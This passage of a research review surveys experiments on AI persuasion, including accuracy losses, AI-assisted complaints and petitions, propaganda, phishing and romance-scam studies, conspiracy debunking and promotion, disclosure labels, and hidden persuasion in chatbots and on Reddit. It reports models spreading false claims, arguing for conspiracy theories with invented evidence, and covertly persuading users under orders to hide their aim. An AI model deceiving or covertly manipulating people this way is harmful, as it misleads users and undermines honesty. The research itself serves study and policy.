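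A campaign that already has a good general message needs to know whether tailored messages persuade better than generic ones. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* found no advantage for GPT-4's tailored messages over its untargeted ones. This may be because the best arguments for a policy appeal to most people, or because GPT-4 misjudged what different groups believe. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, stress that they tested only one model with one prompting method and that they expected later experiments to find a benefit. *Levers* found a very small one.

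A personal profile may add little because a model in a conversation already responds to what the person writes. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites evidence that tailoring works on weak and moderate opinions but not on strong personal ones. A short profile also contains much less than an assistant could learn from months of private conversations, so the small effect in *Levers* may not apply to such an assistant.

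### Emotion and attachment

*Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that models appeal to logic more often than people do, while people rely more on expressions of support and trust. So far, there is only weak evidence that making a model warmer makes it more persuasive. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes recent experiments in which researchers varied a model's emotional language and apparent personality in conversations about charitable giving. These changes affected trust and empathy but did not consistently affect donations.

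A relationship built over many conversations could have a different effect. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with its users. Relationship-seeking models made users more attached, and moderate relationship-seeking produced the most attachment. Attached users may come back, which would give the model more chances to influence them. But people can be attached to a chatbot without adopting its political views. A direct test would compare how much attached and unattached users change their opinions after hearing the same arguments.

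### The cost in accuracy

Most claims the models made in *Levers* were accurate. The automated checker, a version of GPT-4o that could search the web, scored 81% of claims above 50 out of 100, the researchers' threshold for accuracy. Its scores correlated strongly (0.84) with those of professional fact-checkers.

Accuracy fell when the models were instructed to supply information. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims was 78% with other instructions and 62% with these. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

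Under these instructions, GPT-4o also made over 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than ten. At 25 claims, 62% accuracy means about 15 or 16 accurate claims and nine or ten inaccurate ones. At ten claims, 78% accuracy means about eight accurate claims and two inaccurate ones. Participants therefore received roughly twice as many accurate claims but more than four times as many inaccurate ones. In the 500 conversations chosen for maximum persuasion, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average conversation.

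Other changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than its predecessor, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. The reward model lowered the accuracy of open models by 2.2 points. However, training open models to imitate successful conversations raised their accuracy by 4.9 points and left their persuasiveness about the same.

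### Do false claims persuade people?

False claims might help a model persuade, or they might just become more common when it makes more claims. A model that has to produce 25 facts instead of ten probably runs out of the ones it knows well. *Levers* tested this by telling one large open model to use made-up information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but its persuasive effect did not rise. This suggests that inaccuracy is a by-product of making more claims, though the increase was too small for a strong test. Comparing all the conditions gives better evidence. Once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, having more inaccurate ones did not make a model more persuasive.

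The contests with debaters support the same conclusion. The total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between groups, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion and with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. This suggests that false claims persuade about as well as true ones, but no better.

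False claims may matter more when few true ones support a position. In a debate about taxes or housing, a model that can't use a false statistic can usually find a true one that supports the same side, but it has fewer to choose from when promoting a conspiracy theory. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers told a model to promote conspiracy theories using only accurate information. In some conversations, it argued against the theory instead. When it did argue for the theory, it had only 64% of its usual effect. The remaining effect apparently came from presenting accurate facts in a misleading way, which a check of individual claims would miss.

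Newer models differ widely in accuracy. Hackenburg's team compared human persuaders with models ranging from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Some models were more accurate on average than the people, and others were far less accurate. The team instructed every model to supply information when it argued about policy, so the results can't show whether those instructions still reduce accuracy, as they did for GPT-4o. Researchers could find out by fact-checking conversations with and without the instructions, and they wouldn't need to measure anyone's opinion.

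## Do people persuade others better when a model helps them?

A charity, a dissatisfied customer or a fraudster can use a model to write text, give advice or do work cheaply, rather than leave the persuading to it.

A model can help a persuader write more convincing messages, write them faster, or send more of them. It can do one of these without the others. Halving the time to write a letter is useful even if the letter is no better, but extra messages achieve nothing if nobody reads them.

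Very few studies compare persuaders who have a model with similar persuaders without one. Most studies compare text written by a model with text written by people. No public trial seems to have given a model to a random half of a group of campaigners or fundraisers and then counted the votes or donations each half won. The closest is a 2026 study of ordinary people writing about politics.

### The same writers with and without AI

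In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 UK adults for their views on political proposals. For each proposal, participants listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version, which participants could edit until it reflected their opinion. They edited only 23% of the AI versions and preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time.

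In June 2026, 7,996 other people rated the proposals before and after reading some of these paragraphs. The AI versions, written by a model from each participant's list of reasons, moved readers 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than the participants' own paragraphs did. The researchers had chosen 200 pairs in which AI had changed readers' impressions of the text and its writer the least, and 200 in which it had changed them the most. The AI versions had no detectable advantage in the first set and a 2.87-point advantage in the second. Because the 1.41-point figure averages these two extremes, it may not hold for a typical writer.

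Röttger and colleagues conclude that AI is more persuasive where it distorts how the writer comes across. A simpler explanation is that AI replaced weak paragraphs with competent ones, since it generally changed readers' impressions more when the writer's own paragraph was poor. Readers' ratings of how informative the text seemed rose by 23.4 points, the largest change among the impressions measured on a 100-point scale. This fits the link between information and persuasion in conversations with models.

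Some writers became more persuasive with AI help, but for an opinion slightly stronger than their own. Readers judged the AI versions to be 4.5 points more extreme, a change writers generally said they didn't want. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position made no significant difference.

People had a smaller role in an older experiment, *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025), where they chose the best of five messages written by OpenAI models from 2022. The chosen messages raised support for a smoking ban by 5.0 points and for an assault weapons ban by 2.4. Messages written by people raised support by 3.4 and 2.4 points, and the differences were not significant. The chosen messages did 0.9 points better than unselected AI messages, so choosing may have helped a little, but this difference narrowly missed significance (p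 = 0.052).

### Complaints about financial companies

The best evidence of a practical benefit comes from complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a regulator that requires companies to respond. In *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, Shin, Kim and Shin (2026) ran a commercial AI detector on 1,134,512 complaints from March 2015 to March 2024. The share that the detector rated at least 99% likely to be AI-written rose from almost zero before ChatGPT's release to 9.8% in the final month.

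After ChatGPT's release, companies granted relief, such as a refund or easier loan terms, for 49.3% of the AI-written complaints and 39.9% of the human-written ones. This gap could overstate AI's usefulness if people who choose AI are better organised or have stronger cases, or understate it if they struggle to write a convincing complaint.

Shin and colleagues dealt with this by using instrumental variables, a method that relies on factors that make people more likely to use AI but don't otherwise affect how a company responds. They used two features of the area each complaint came from, both measured before ChatGPT existed: the share of households with internet access and the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home. Complaints from areas where either share was higher were more likely to be AI-written. If companies have no other reason to treat those areas differently,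 the extra relief in areas with more AI use must come from AI. The estimated gain was 6.9 percentage points (95% interval 4.9 to 8.9).

In the raw figures, AI-written complaints had about 1.46 times the odds of relief. Comparing complaints about the same issue from the same period lowers the odds ratio to 1.22, so some of the raw gap came from people using AI more for the kinds of complaint that tend to succeed. Adding the instruments and further controls raises it to 1.40. The researchers conclude that AI appealed most to people who would otherwise have been less likely to get relief.

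They also checked 624,588 complaints from before ChatGPT and found no significant relationship between the two features and relief, which supports the method. But another of their checks raises a doubt. After ChatGPT's release, relief rose more in areas where people took up AI than in areas where nobody did, by an estimated 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points if this is a change in probability like the main estimate. With a gain of 6.9 points per AI-written complaint, AI would need to have written more than 80% of the complaints in those areas to produce that rise, and the national share never reached 10%. Something else probably changed in those areas too, and the instruments may reflect part of that change.

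Three experiments with 1,010 people avoid this problem. Participants read real complaints, some of which ChatGPT had edited without changing the facts, and rated how likely they would be to offer compensation. On a seven-point scale, editing raised the ratings by about 0.3 points in the first two experiments. In the third, where the edited complaints were no longer than the originals, the gain was 0.17, so length may explain part of the effect. Participants in the last two experiments had worked in finance, but they were not spending a company's money. AI probably does help people get relief, though the estimate of 6.9 points may be too high.

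### Petitions that read better but did no better

Petitions are a useful contrast because nobody has to read them. In 2023, Change.org added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. People in the US, Britain and Canada had full access to it eleven weeks before people in Australia did. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) compared how petitions changed in the two groups of countries over that period. The launch date determined who had access, so this comparison mostly avoids the problem that AI users differ from other people.

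The tool wrote more than half of the petitions started by people who had access to it. The typical petition became about 50% longer, and independent raters judged petitions written with access to be much more persuasive. But the share that received at least one comment within 30 days changed by −2.5 percentage points (95% interval −6.4 to 1.3), and signatures didn't improve either, so any benefit from the tool was very small.

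Corpus and colleagues suggest that the drafts lacked the local and personal detail that makes people care, that readers suspected AI, or that people who put less work into a petition did less to share it. The last explanation would account for the contrast with complaints, because a company has to respond to a complaint however little effort went into it, while a petition depends on its author to find readers. A trial could test this by giving everyone a finished draft and asking a random half to rewrite it before posting.

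### Health messages and difficult conversations

Research on health campaigns mostly compares a model's messages with human ones. *A comparison of the persuasiveness of human and ChatGPT generated pro-vaccine messages* (Xia, Song and Zhu, 2025) asked 60 people to judge messages in favour of the HPV vaccine. GPT-4's messages did better on some topics, such as side effects and stigma, and human messages did better on others. The review of 121 experiments summarised in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* found that AI influenced behaviour more than people did when the messages were one-way, but not in live chats. A health department could save money by using a model's messages even if they were only as good as its own, but neither result shows whether its staff would write better ones with a model's help.

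*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model could help people in difficult conversations, although the aim was understanding, not persuasion. The study paired 1,574 Americans who disagreed about gun laws. In a random half of the conversations, GPT-3 suggested more polite or understanding ways for one person to phrase some of their messages. The people who received suggestions accepted two-thirds of them.

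Compared with people in unassisted conversations, the other person rated the conversation about 4 percentage points better and became about 2.5 points more willing to respect opponents' views. But neither person's opinion on gun laws changed any more than in the unassisted conversations. The researchers found no lasting effect when they contacted participants again almost three months later.

A model can also coach people beforehand. Hackenburg and colleagues found that when debaters studied the AI that had beaten them, its lead narrowed but did not disappear. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants to AI coaching, short training videos, both or no feedback, but models played the people whom participants practised comforting. *Conversation Coach* (2026) describes a tool that tens of thousands of managers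 have used to rehearse hard conversations with staff. Its developers acknowledge they haven't shown that rehearsal improves the real conversations.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

The clearest case of a harmful campaign adopting AI is DC Weekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. It mostly copied articles from other sites until September 2023, when it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles with a political slant. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared the site's output before and after the change, using 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

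Daily output rose to 2.4 times its level in the site's busier earlier months. The researchers chose that baseline because output had dropped shortly before the switch, and using those weeks would have exaggerated the gain. Articles also spread more evenly over 28 topics, with a measure of evenness rising from 0.29 to 0.45.

To see whether quality suffered, the researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from each period. Articles from both periods increased readers' agreement with their main claims. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

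That comparison is more favourable to AI than it may seem. The older articles were copies of pieces by professional writers at partisan outlets, so the AI rewrites did about as well as practised propaganda. The evidence on output is weaker. The study had no similar site without AI as a control, and Wack and colleagues can't rule out other changes inside the operation at the same time. The site also switched to different sources, which could have widened its range of topics by itself. More articles don't necessarily mean more readers, either for this site or for state influence operations in general.

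### Phishing and false trust

One of the few experiments that include people working both with and without a model is about fraud. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) randomly divided 101 volunteers into four groups and sent them simulated phishing emails. The volunteers had agreed to receive marketing emails and learned the study's real purpose afterwards.

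| Source of the email | Recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam (control) | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI alone | 54% |
| AI with human help | 56% |

Uplift is measured here by comparing human experts with AI that had human help, and the two groups differed by about one click. With roughly 25 people per group, the true difference could be more than 20 percentage points in either direction. The large gap between AI and the control group shows mainly that generic spam works badly. Heiding and colleagues expect criminals to gain mostly from lower costs, and calculate that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable with large audiences. That figure depends on their assumptions about costs and income, because the study involved no actual fraud.

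*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) tested the slower trust-building that romance scams depend on. For seven days, 22 participants messaged a human operator and a model, believing both were people. They trusted the model significantly more, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the operator. The model worked alone, so the result suggests fraudsters could replace some of their labour with models. It doesn't show how much more a fraudster would achieve by supervising many conversations at once.

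Larger trials are hard to justify because a realistic test of fraud means deceiving people. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) cites such ethical concerns as the reason for asking volunteers how suspicious the emails looked instead of measuring whether targets fell for them. Evidence on harmful uplift will therefore probably remain more limited than evidence on petitions and complaints.

### When do cheaper messages reach more people?

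A model can help a campaign persuade more people by making messages cheaper, even if they are no more convincing. Suppose a campaign has £1,000, each message costs £1, and 2% of recipients are persuaded. The campaign reaches 1,000 people and persuades 20. If a model cuts the cost to 10p per message and the 2% rate stays the same, the campaign can reach 10,000 people and persuade 200 on the same budget.

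This assumes that the model makes the whole operation cheaper, but it usually cuts only the cost of writing. If writing accounts for 40p of each £1 and delivery for the other 60p, cutting the cost of writing by nine-tenths lowers the total to 64p. The campaign then reaches about 1,560 people instead of 10,000. Savings are greatest where writing is most of the budget, as in long individual conversations, and smallest for advertisements, where everyone sees the same text.

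The example also assumes that the extra 9,000 people are as easy to persuade as the first 1,000. A sensible campaign starts with the people it is most likely to persuade, so later messages will probably persuade a smaller share. Some persuaders also have no use for extra messages. Participation on Change.org didn't rise when the drafting tool became available, probably because the writing had held few people back.

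Competitors can adopt the same tool. On the job site Freelancer.com, employers used to learn something about applicants from how well their applications were written. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) found that AI had disrupted this signal. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) found that employers began to rely more on applicants' past work on the site, and found no evidence that overall hiring or wages changed. Polished letters written with AI may help the first applicants who use them, but they can't win more jobs for everyone. People who use AI to complain about their bank could likewise gain less if companies come to expect well-written complaints.

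Repetition is one reason extra messages could achieve more than the example suggests. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes the "illusory truth effect", in which people judge a claim to be truer after seeing it several times. A propagandist with ten times as many messages could therefore send them to the same 1,000 people instead of looking for 9,000 new ones. Whether that works better depends on how quickly the effect of each repetition fades and whether readers notice they are being targeted.

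## Can persuasive models correct false beliefs as well as spread them, and do warnings help?

Most persuasion experiments concern policies and candidates, about which people can reasonably disagree. Conspiracy theories allow a clearer test of whether AI persuasion leaves people better or worse informed, because most of the theories in these studies are false.

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. They gave each person's explanation to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and instructed it to argue against the theory. The conversations had three rounds and lasted 8.4 minutes on average. A control group talked with the model about something neutral, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets.

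Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20%. On a 100-point scale, it fell 16.8 points further than in the control group in the first main experiment, and 12.3 points further in the second. In the first experiment, 27.4% of people dropped below the midpoint of the scale after the conversation, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Many of the rest were less sure than before. Among people who said the theory was extremely important to them, the effect was only 5.8 points.

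Belief had not significantly recovered when participants in the first experiment were contacted again after ten days and after two months. Political persuasion usually fades faster, as it did in Lin's American study. Perhaps people tend to remember why a piece of evidence is wrong once they learn the reason, but keep hearing new arguments about candidates, though that is a guess.

These figures come from the original paper, which contained errors. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, published in *Science* in 2026, reports that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues' corrected data, posted in September 2026, cover 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190. The researchers still report a fall of about 20% that lasted two months. Retraction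 Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* adds that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the result in two experiments. The main finding therefore looks sound, even if some of the figures change.

### Why the conversations worked

Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected that earlier efforts to debunk false beliefs had failed because they were too general. Committed believers often know more about their theory than sceptics do, and two people can believe the same theory for different reasons. A standard rebuttal may not mention the evidence that convinced a particular person, but a model can address it directly. The model also relied mainly on accurate claims. A professional fact-checker reviewed 128 claims from a sample of conversations and rated 127 as true and one as misleading.

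*Just the Facts* tested this explanation by giving 1,297 people one of eight versions of the conversation. The effect survived when participants knew that the AI wanted to change their minds, when they had to debate it and when it kept its answers short. It disappeared only when the model had to persuade people without any counterevidence. The effect doesn't seem to depend on people trusting machines, either. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 955 people in which the conversations also worked when participants thought the AI was a human.

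Facts are scarce just after a shocking event, when new conspiracy theories spread fastest. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) studied 472 Americans within 11 days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, and 1,042 within eight days of the September 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. All of them suspected a conspiracy. Talking with a model about the event lowered belief by 7.0 and 7.5 points compared with talking about something else. The reductions were 5.6 and 6.5 points compared with reading a list of the known facts, so the list alone lowered belief by only about one point.

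After the assassination attempt on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the model's replies relied less on evidence than in conversations about older conspiracy theories. They included more questions and more advice to wait for reliable information. This may be why the effect was smaller than in the original study, although the participants and models also differed.

### Vaccination, COVID-19 and partisan hostility

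Chatbots did no better than written material in a trial with parents deciding about the HPV vaccine. *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (2025) compared two chatbots, which parents used for about three minutes, with government leaflets and similar materials. The materials raised parents' intention to vaccinate by 0.53 standard deviations compared with no intervention, and the chatbots raised it by 0.48 and 0.33. After 45 days, only the written materials still had an effect. None of the three increased the number of parents who reported vaccinating their child.

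Parents may share a few questions that a good leaflet can answer, while conspiracy believers' reasons vary more. The HPV trial's conversations were also less than half as long as those in the conspiracy study. But the HPV paper cites recent randomised trials in China in which AI tools increased pneumococcal vaccination or the completion of HIV self-tests, so such tools can sometimes change behaviour.

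The conspiracy results extend to health beliefs. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), people debated a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot. Their belief in the theory fell by 7.1 points, while belief in a control group rose by 0.8.

In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce hostility between political parties. In September 2025, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discussed an issue of their choice with a GPT-4.1 chatbot. The chatbot presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with the participant. The researchers measured hostility by how much warmer people felt towards their own party than towards the other, a gap that averaged 47.5 points at the start.

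The comparison group talked with a supporter of their own party who agreed with them. Relative to that group, talking with a supporter of the other party who agreed narrowed the gap by 5.3 points, mainly because people felt warmer towards the other party. Talking with a supporter of their own party who disagreed narrowed it by 3.1 points, mainly because people felt cooler towards their own party, which is less clearly a benefit. Neither kind of conversation noticeably changed people's opinions on the issue.

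People who talked with an agreeable chatbot opponent also came to see the other party's views as 11.3 points closer to their own. This shift may not have made their perceptions more accurate, because a chatbot playing a Republican is poor evidence of what Republicans think. Nearly all the effects had disappeared when 1,627 of the participants completed a second survey at least four weeks later.

### Persuading people to believe conspiracy theories

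The method that corrects false beliefs can also create them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), which updates *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued either for it or against it. The table shows how far belief moved on a 100-point scale, and how many of the model's relevant claims were false when it argued for the theory.

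| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

On average, GPT-4o was about as persuasive when arguing for a theory as when arguing against it, unless it had to be accurate. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference. But in the first experiment, large shifts toward the truth were more common than large shifts away from it. Of the people who heard arguments against their theory, 16% moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it.

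Telling the model to be accurate cut the effect of promoting a theory by more than 60% and left debunking about as effective as before. Part of this reduction came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory and belief in it fell by 14.4 points. In the other conversations, the model kept nearly two-thirds of its usual effect, so a model that always argued for the theory would lose only about a third of its influence if it were limited to accurate claims.

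A propagandist would not give a model this instruction, so developers would have to build the restriction in. GPT-5.2 shows that this is possible. The researchers gave it the same permission to invent evidence as Claude, Gemini and Grok, but it argued for the theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was told to. In the conversations where it was supposed to increase belief, belief fell by 14.0 points on average.

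Immediate correction also worked. After the first experiment, the researchers told participants that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. People misled by real propagandists are unlikely to get a personal correction minutes later, so their false beliefs may last much longer.

### Labels, disclosure and warnings

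The simplest protection is to tell people that a text comes from AI. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a little-discussed policy, such as importing medicines, with a label crediting an expert AI, a label crediting a human expert, or no label. The messages moved opinion by 9.7 points on average. The AI label changed this by 0.1 points compared with no label (95% interval −1.7 to 2.0), although nearly everyone believed the label. Labels also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was.

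*Labeling AI-generated media online* found that labels lowered belief in what AI-generated images seemed to show by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in two experiments. Unlike an argument, which can be equally good whoever wrote it, a photograph is evidence only if a camera took it.

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested this kind of notice on 1,500 UK adults in the week before the rule took effect. A chatbot argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign.

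Participants' opinions moved 12.6 points without a notice and 13.1 points when a card and a banner identified the chatbot as AI. The notice added little information, since at least 98% of participants in every group recognised that they were talking to an AI. A third group saw the same notice plus the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim. Their opinions moved only 6.3 points. They also argued back more and judged the campaign's methods less acceptable.

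We can't tell which part of the disclosure had this effect. Learning that a chatbot has orders to hide its purpose could make anyone suspicious, and an honest campaign would have no such order to disclose. A campaign could also lie about its instructions, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

A general warning can be given whether or not a campaign is honest. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that models can be confident but wrong, may present information selectively and can be instructed to persuade. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced opinion change by 48% (interval 37% to 60%). Also telling participants which side the model would take did not reduce it significantly further.

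Disclosure and warnings each cut persuasion by about half, but disclosure reduced it by nearly 7 points and the warnings by about 2, so the percentages are a poor guide to which protection is stronger. The gap is partly because opinions on housing, the subject of the larger warning experiment, moved relatively little even without a warning. Both experiments also measured the effect immediately after a single notice, and people who see the same warning every day may stop noticing it.

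### Do warnings weaken accurate information too?

Orchinik and Rand found that the warning did not significantly reduce trust in AI generally. Trust fell by an estimated 0.8 points out of 100, with an interval from a fall of 2.4 to a rise of 0.7. But they tested the warning on political issues with reasonable arguments on both sides, and they say it may work differently on factual beliefs. A person can also keep trusting AI in general while dismissing a particular correction.

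Some warnings weaken the effect of accurate information. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) instructed GPT-4.1 to stay truthful and had it talk with 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources on the other political side, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from the opposing party. This warning reduced the correction of their views by 28% (interval 16% to 40%) and slightly lowered their trust in chatbots.

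That message was closer to a political attack than to Orchinik and Rand's neutral warning, and nearly three-quarters of the correction remained despite it. In *Just the Facts*, debunking still worked when people knew the AI was trying to persuade them, so disclosing that aim need not make a good argument ineffective.

Even just labelling a chatbot as AI may sometimes make it less effective at correcting false beliefs. Ballot and colleagues told some participants that their chatbot was human, and those participants' belief in the COVID-19 conspiracy theory fell by about 13 points, nearly twice as much as among participants who knew it was an AI. The comparison may favour the human label, because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted they were talking to a human and may have been harder to persuade. However, the excluded people were similar to those who stayed in initial beliefs, age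 and education. Boissin's team had found no such difference for conspiracy theories in general, so people may be especially wary of AI on health, or warier of it than they used to be.

An ideal warning would reduce misleading persuasion more than accurate persuasion. Suppose instead that a warning halves the effect of both, and that each normally moves belief by 12 points. If one conversation in ten is misleading, the warning prevents 6 points of harm in that conversation but loses 6 points of benefit in each of the other nine. This tradeoff improves if the warning appears mainly where misleading persuasion is likely, so a notice on a campaign's chatbot is easier to justify than the same notice on every answer about vaccines.

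### What would people hear otherwise?

One argument for tolerating AI persuasion is that ordinary advocacy is selective too. Canvassers and party leaflets leave out the other side's best points, and few people check what a canvasser tells them. If a chatbot replaces them, what people hear may be no more one-sided than before. It might even contain fewer falsehoods, since some of the models in the contests with debaters were more accurate than the human persuaders. On this view, AI persuasion should be compared with what people would otherwise have heard rather than with a perfectly balanced briefing.

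In these studies, the benefit of using a chatbot depended on what it replaced. Chatbots did better than a list of facts after the two shootings, but no better than public health materials on HPV, and they left voters about as well informed as a search engine did. Because chatbots are cheap to run, they may also add to existing advocacy instead of replacing it. If a chatbot strengthens someone's vague doubts about the moon landing, and they would otherwise have heard nothing more about it, they are worse off.

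The main reply is that listeners can't tell whether a persuader is accurate. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues write that people "cannot audit veracity mid-conversation", and their participants' ratings support this. In the first experiment, people rated the arguments of the model promoting conspiracy theories as stronger than those of the model debunking them (4.1 compared with 3.8 out of 5), and said it gave them more new information. If audiences preferred accurate persuaders, campaigns would have a reason to use accurate models. Without that incentive, accuracy depends on the people who build and instruct the model.

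This reply also applies to human advocates, whose false claims are just as hard to spot in conversation. So it doesn't show that replacing them with AI is harmful, but it does mean that listeners won't reliably make the replacement an improvement.

People seem more careful about what they repeat than about what they believe. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. Debunking lowered the proportion who would publicly support the theory by 23.9 percentage points. Claude and Grok, which had strongly increased belief, raised it by only about 9 points each, and neither increase was statistically significant. Nobody published these posts, but the difference suggests that false beliefs may spread less easily from person to person than from a chatbot to its user.

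## Does persuasion measured in experiments appear outside them?

In almost every persuasion experiment described so far, people agreed to have a conversation and earned money for it. Outside experiments, people can ignore a chatbot, change the subject or close the window.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. It randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a chatbot with the hidden aim of arguing against their initial view on a certain economic policy whenever that policy came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, then had a single conversation in which a model openly tried to persuade them.

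The one open conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, more than ten times the 0.034 shift from eight weeks of hidden arguments. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the open conversation had an effect of 21 percentage points and the hidden arguments had an effect of 1 point.

The hidden arguments could easily have had no effect. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and a simple comparison of two such groups has a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations either way. Adjusting for people's initial views would narrow that margin. Even at the top of the range, the hidden arguments would have had only a third of the effect of the open conversation.

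The most likely explanation for the small effect is that the hidden chatbot seldom got a chance to argue. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes, homework and emails may go weeks without mentioning an economic policy. When the policy does come up, the user usually wants help with something else, and a chatbot that has to hide its aim can't make dozens of claims for one side. Stubborn views can't explain the small effect, because a single open conversation changed views on the same policy a lot. Timing may also matter, since that conversation came at the end, while the effect of an argument from the second week had six weeks to fade.

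Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly varying how often the chatbot raises the policy. Comparing users who mentioned the policy often with users who rarely did would be misleading, because the first group probably cares more about it.

Results for a single economic policy are also a poor guide to persuasion on topics people often raise with chatbots, such as their health, their savings or what to buy. Someone who asks which phone to choose gives the chatbot a chance to persuade them from the first message. The experiment is good evidence that hidden political persuasion is weak when politics seldom comes up, but not that hidden persuasion is weak in general.

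### The secret experiment on Reddit

An earlier field experiment seemed to find very strong persuasion. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users. People post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes their mind, they can award it a "delta".

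*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a short anonymous summary, describes three conditions. In the generic condition, models received only the post they were answering. In the personalised condition, they also received guesses about the writer's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the writer's previous posts. The third condition used a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned deltas. In every condition, models drafted 16 replies to each post, and another model chose which one to publish.

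Personalised comments earned a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17%, and those from the specially trained model 9%, compared with 3% for human comments. Later laboratory studies also found that personal data added little and that training a model to imitate successful persuasion didn't help.

The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but excluded more than half of them from their analysis because the posts were later deleted. If the three conditions were about equal in size, and none of the deleted posts would have produced a delta, AI's overall success rate would fall from about 15% to a little under 7%. That is still more than twice the human rate, so deletions alone probably don't explain the result. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* raises other problems, including that the study did not control for bots and trolls or for the forum's reward system. A delta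 is a public courtesy as well as a sign of a changed mind, and the human comparison includes many people who wrote hasty replies.

The results are easier to reconcile with Kalla's if we consider the audience. People on r/ChangeMyView had asked strangers to argue with them. Although the experiment took place outside a laboratory, its audience wanted to hear the model's arguments, which is the condition that most helps a model persuade.

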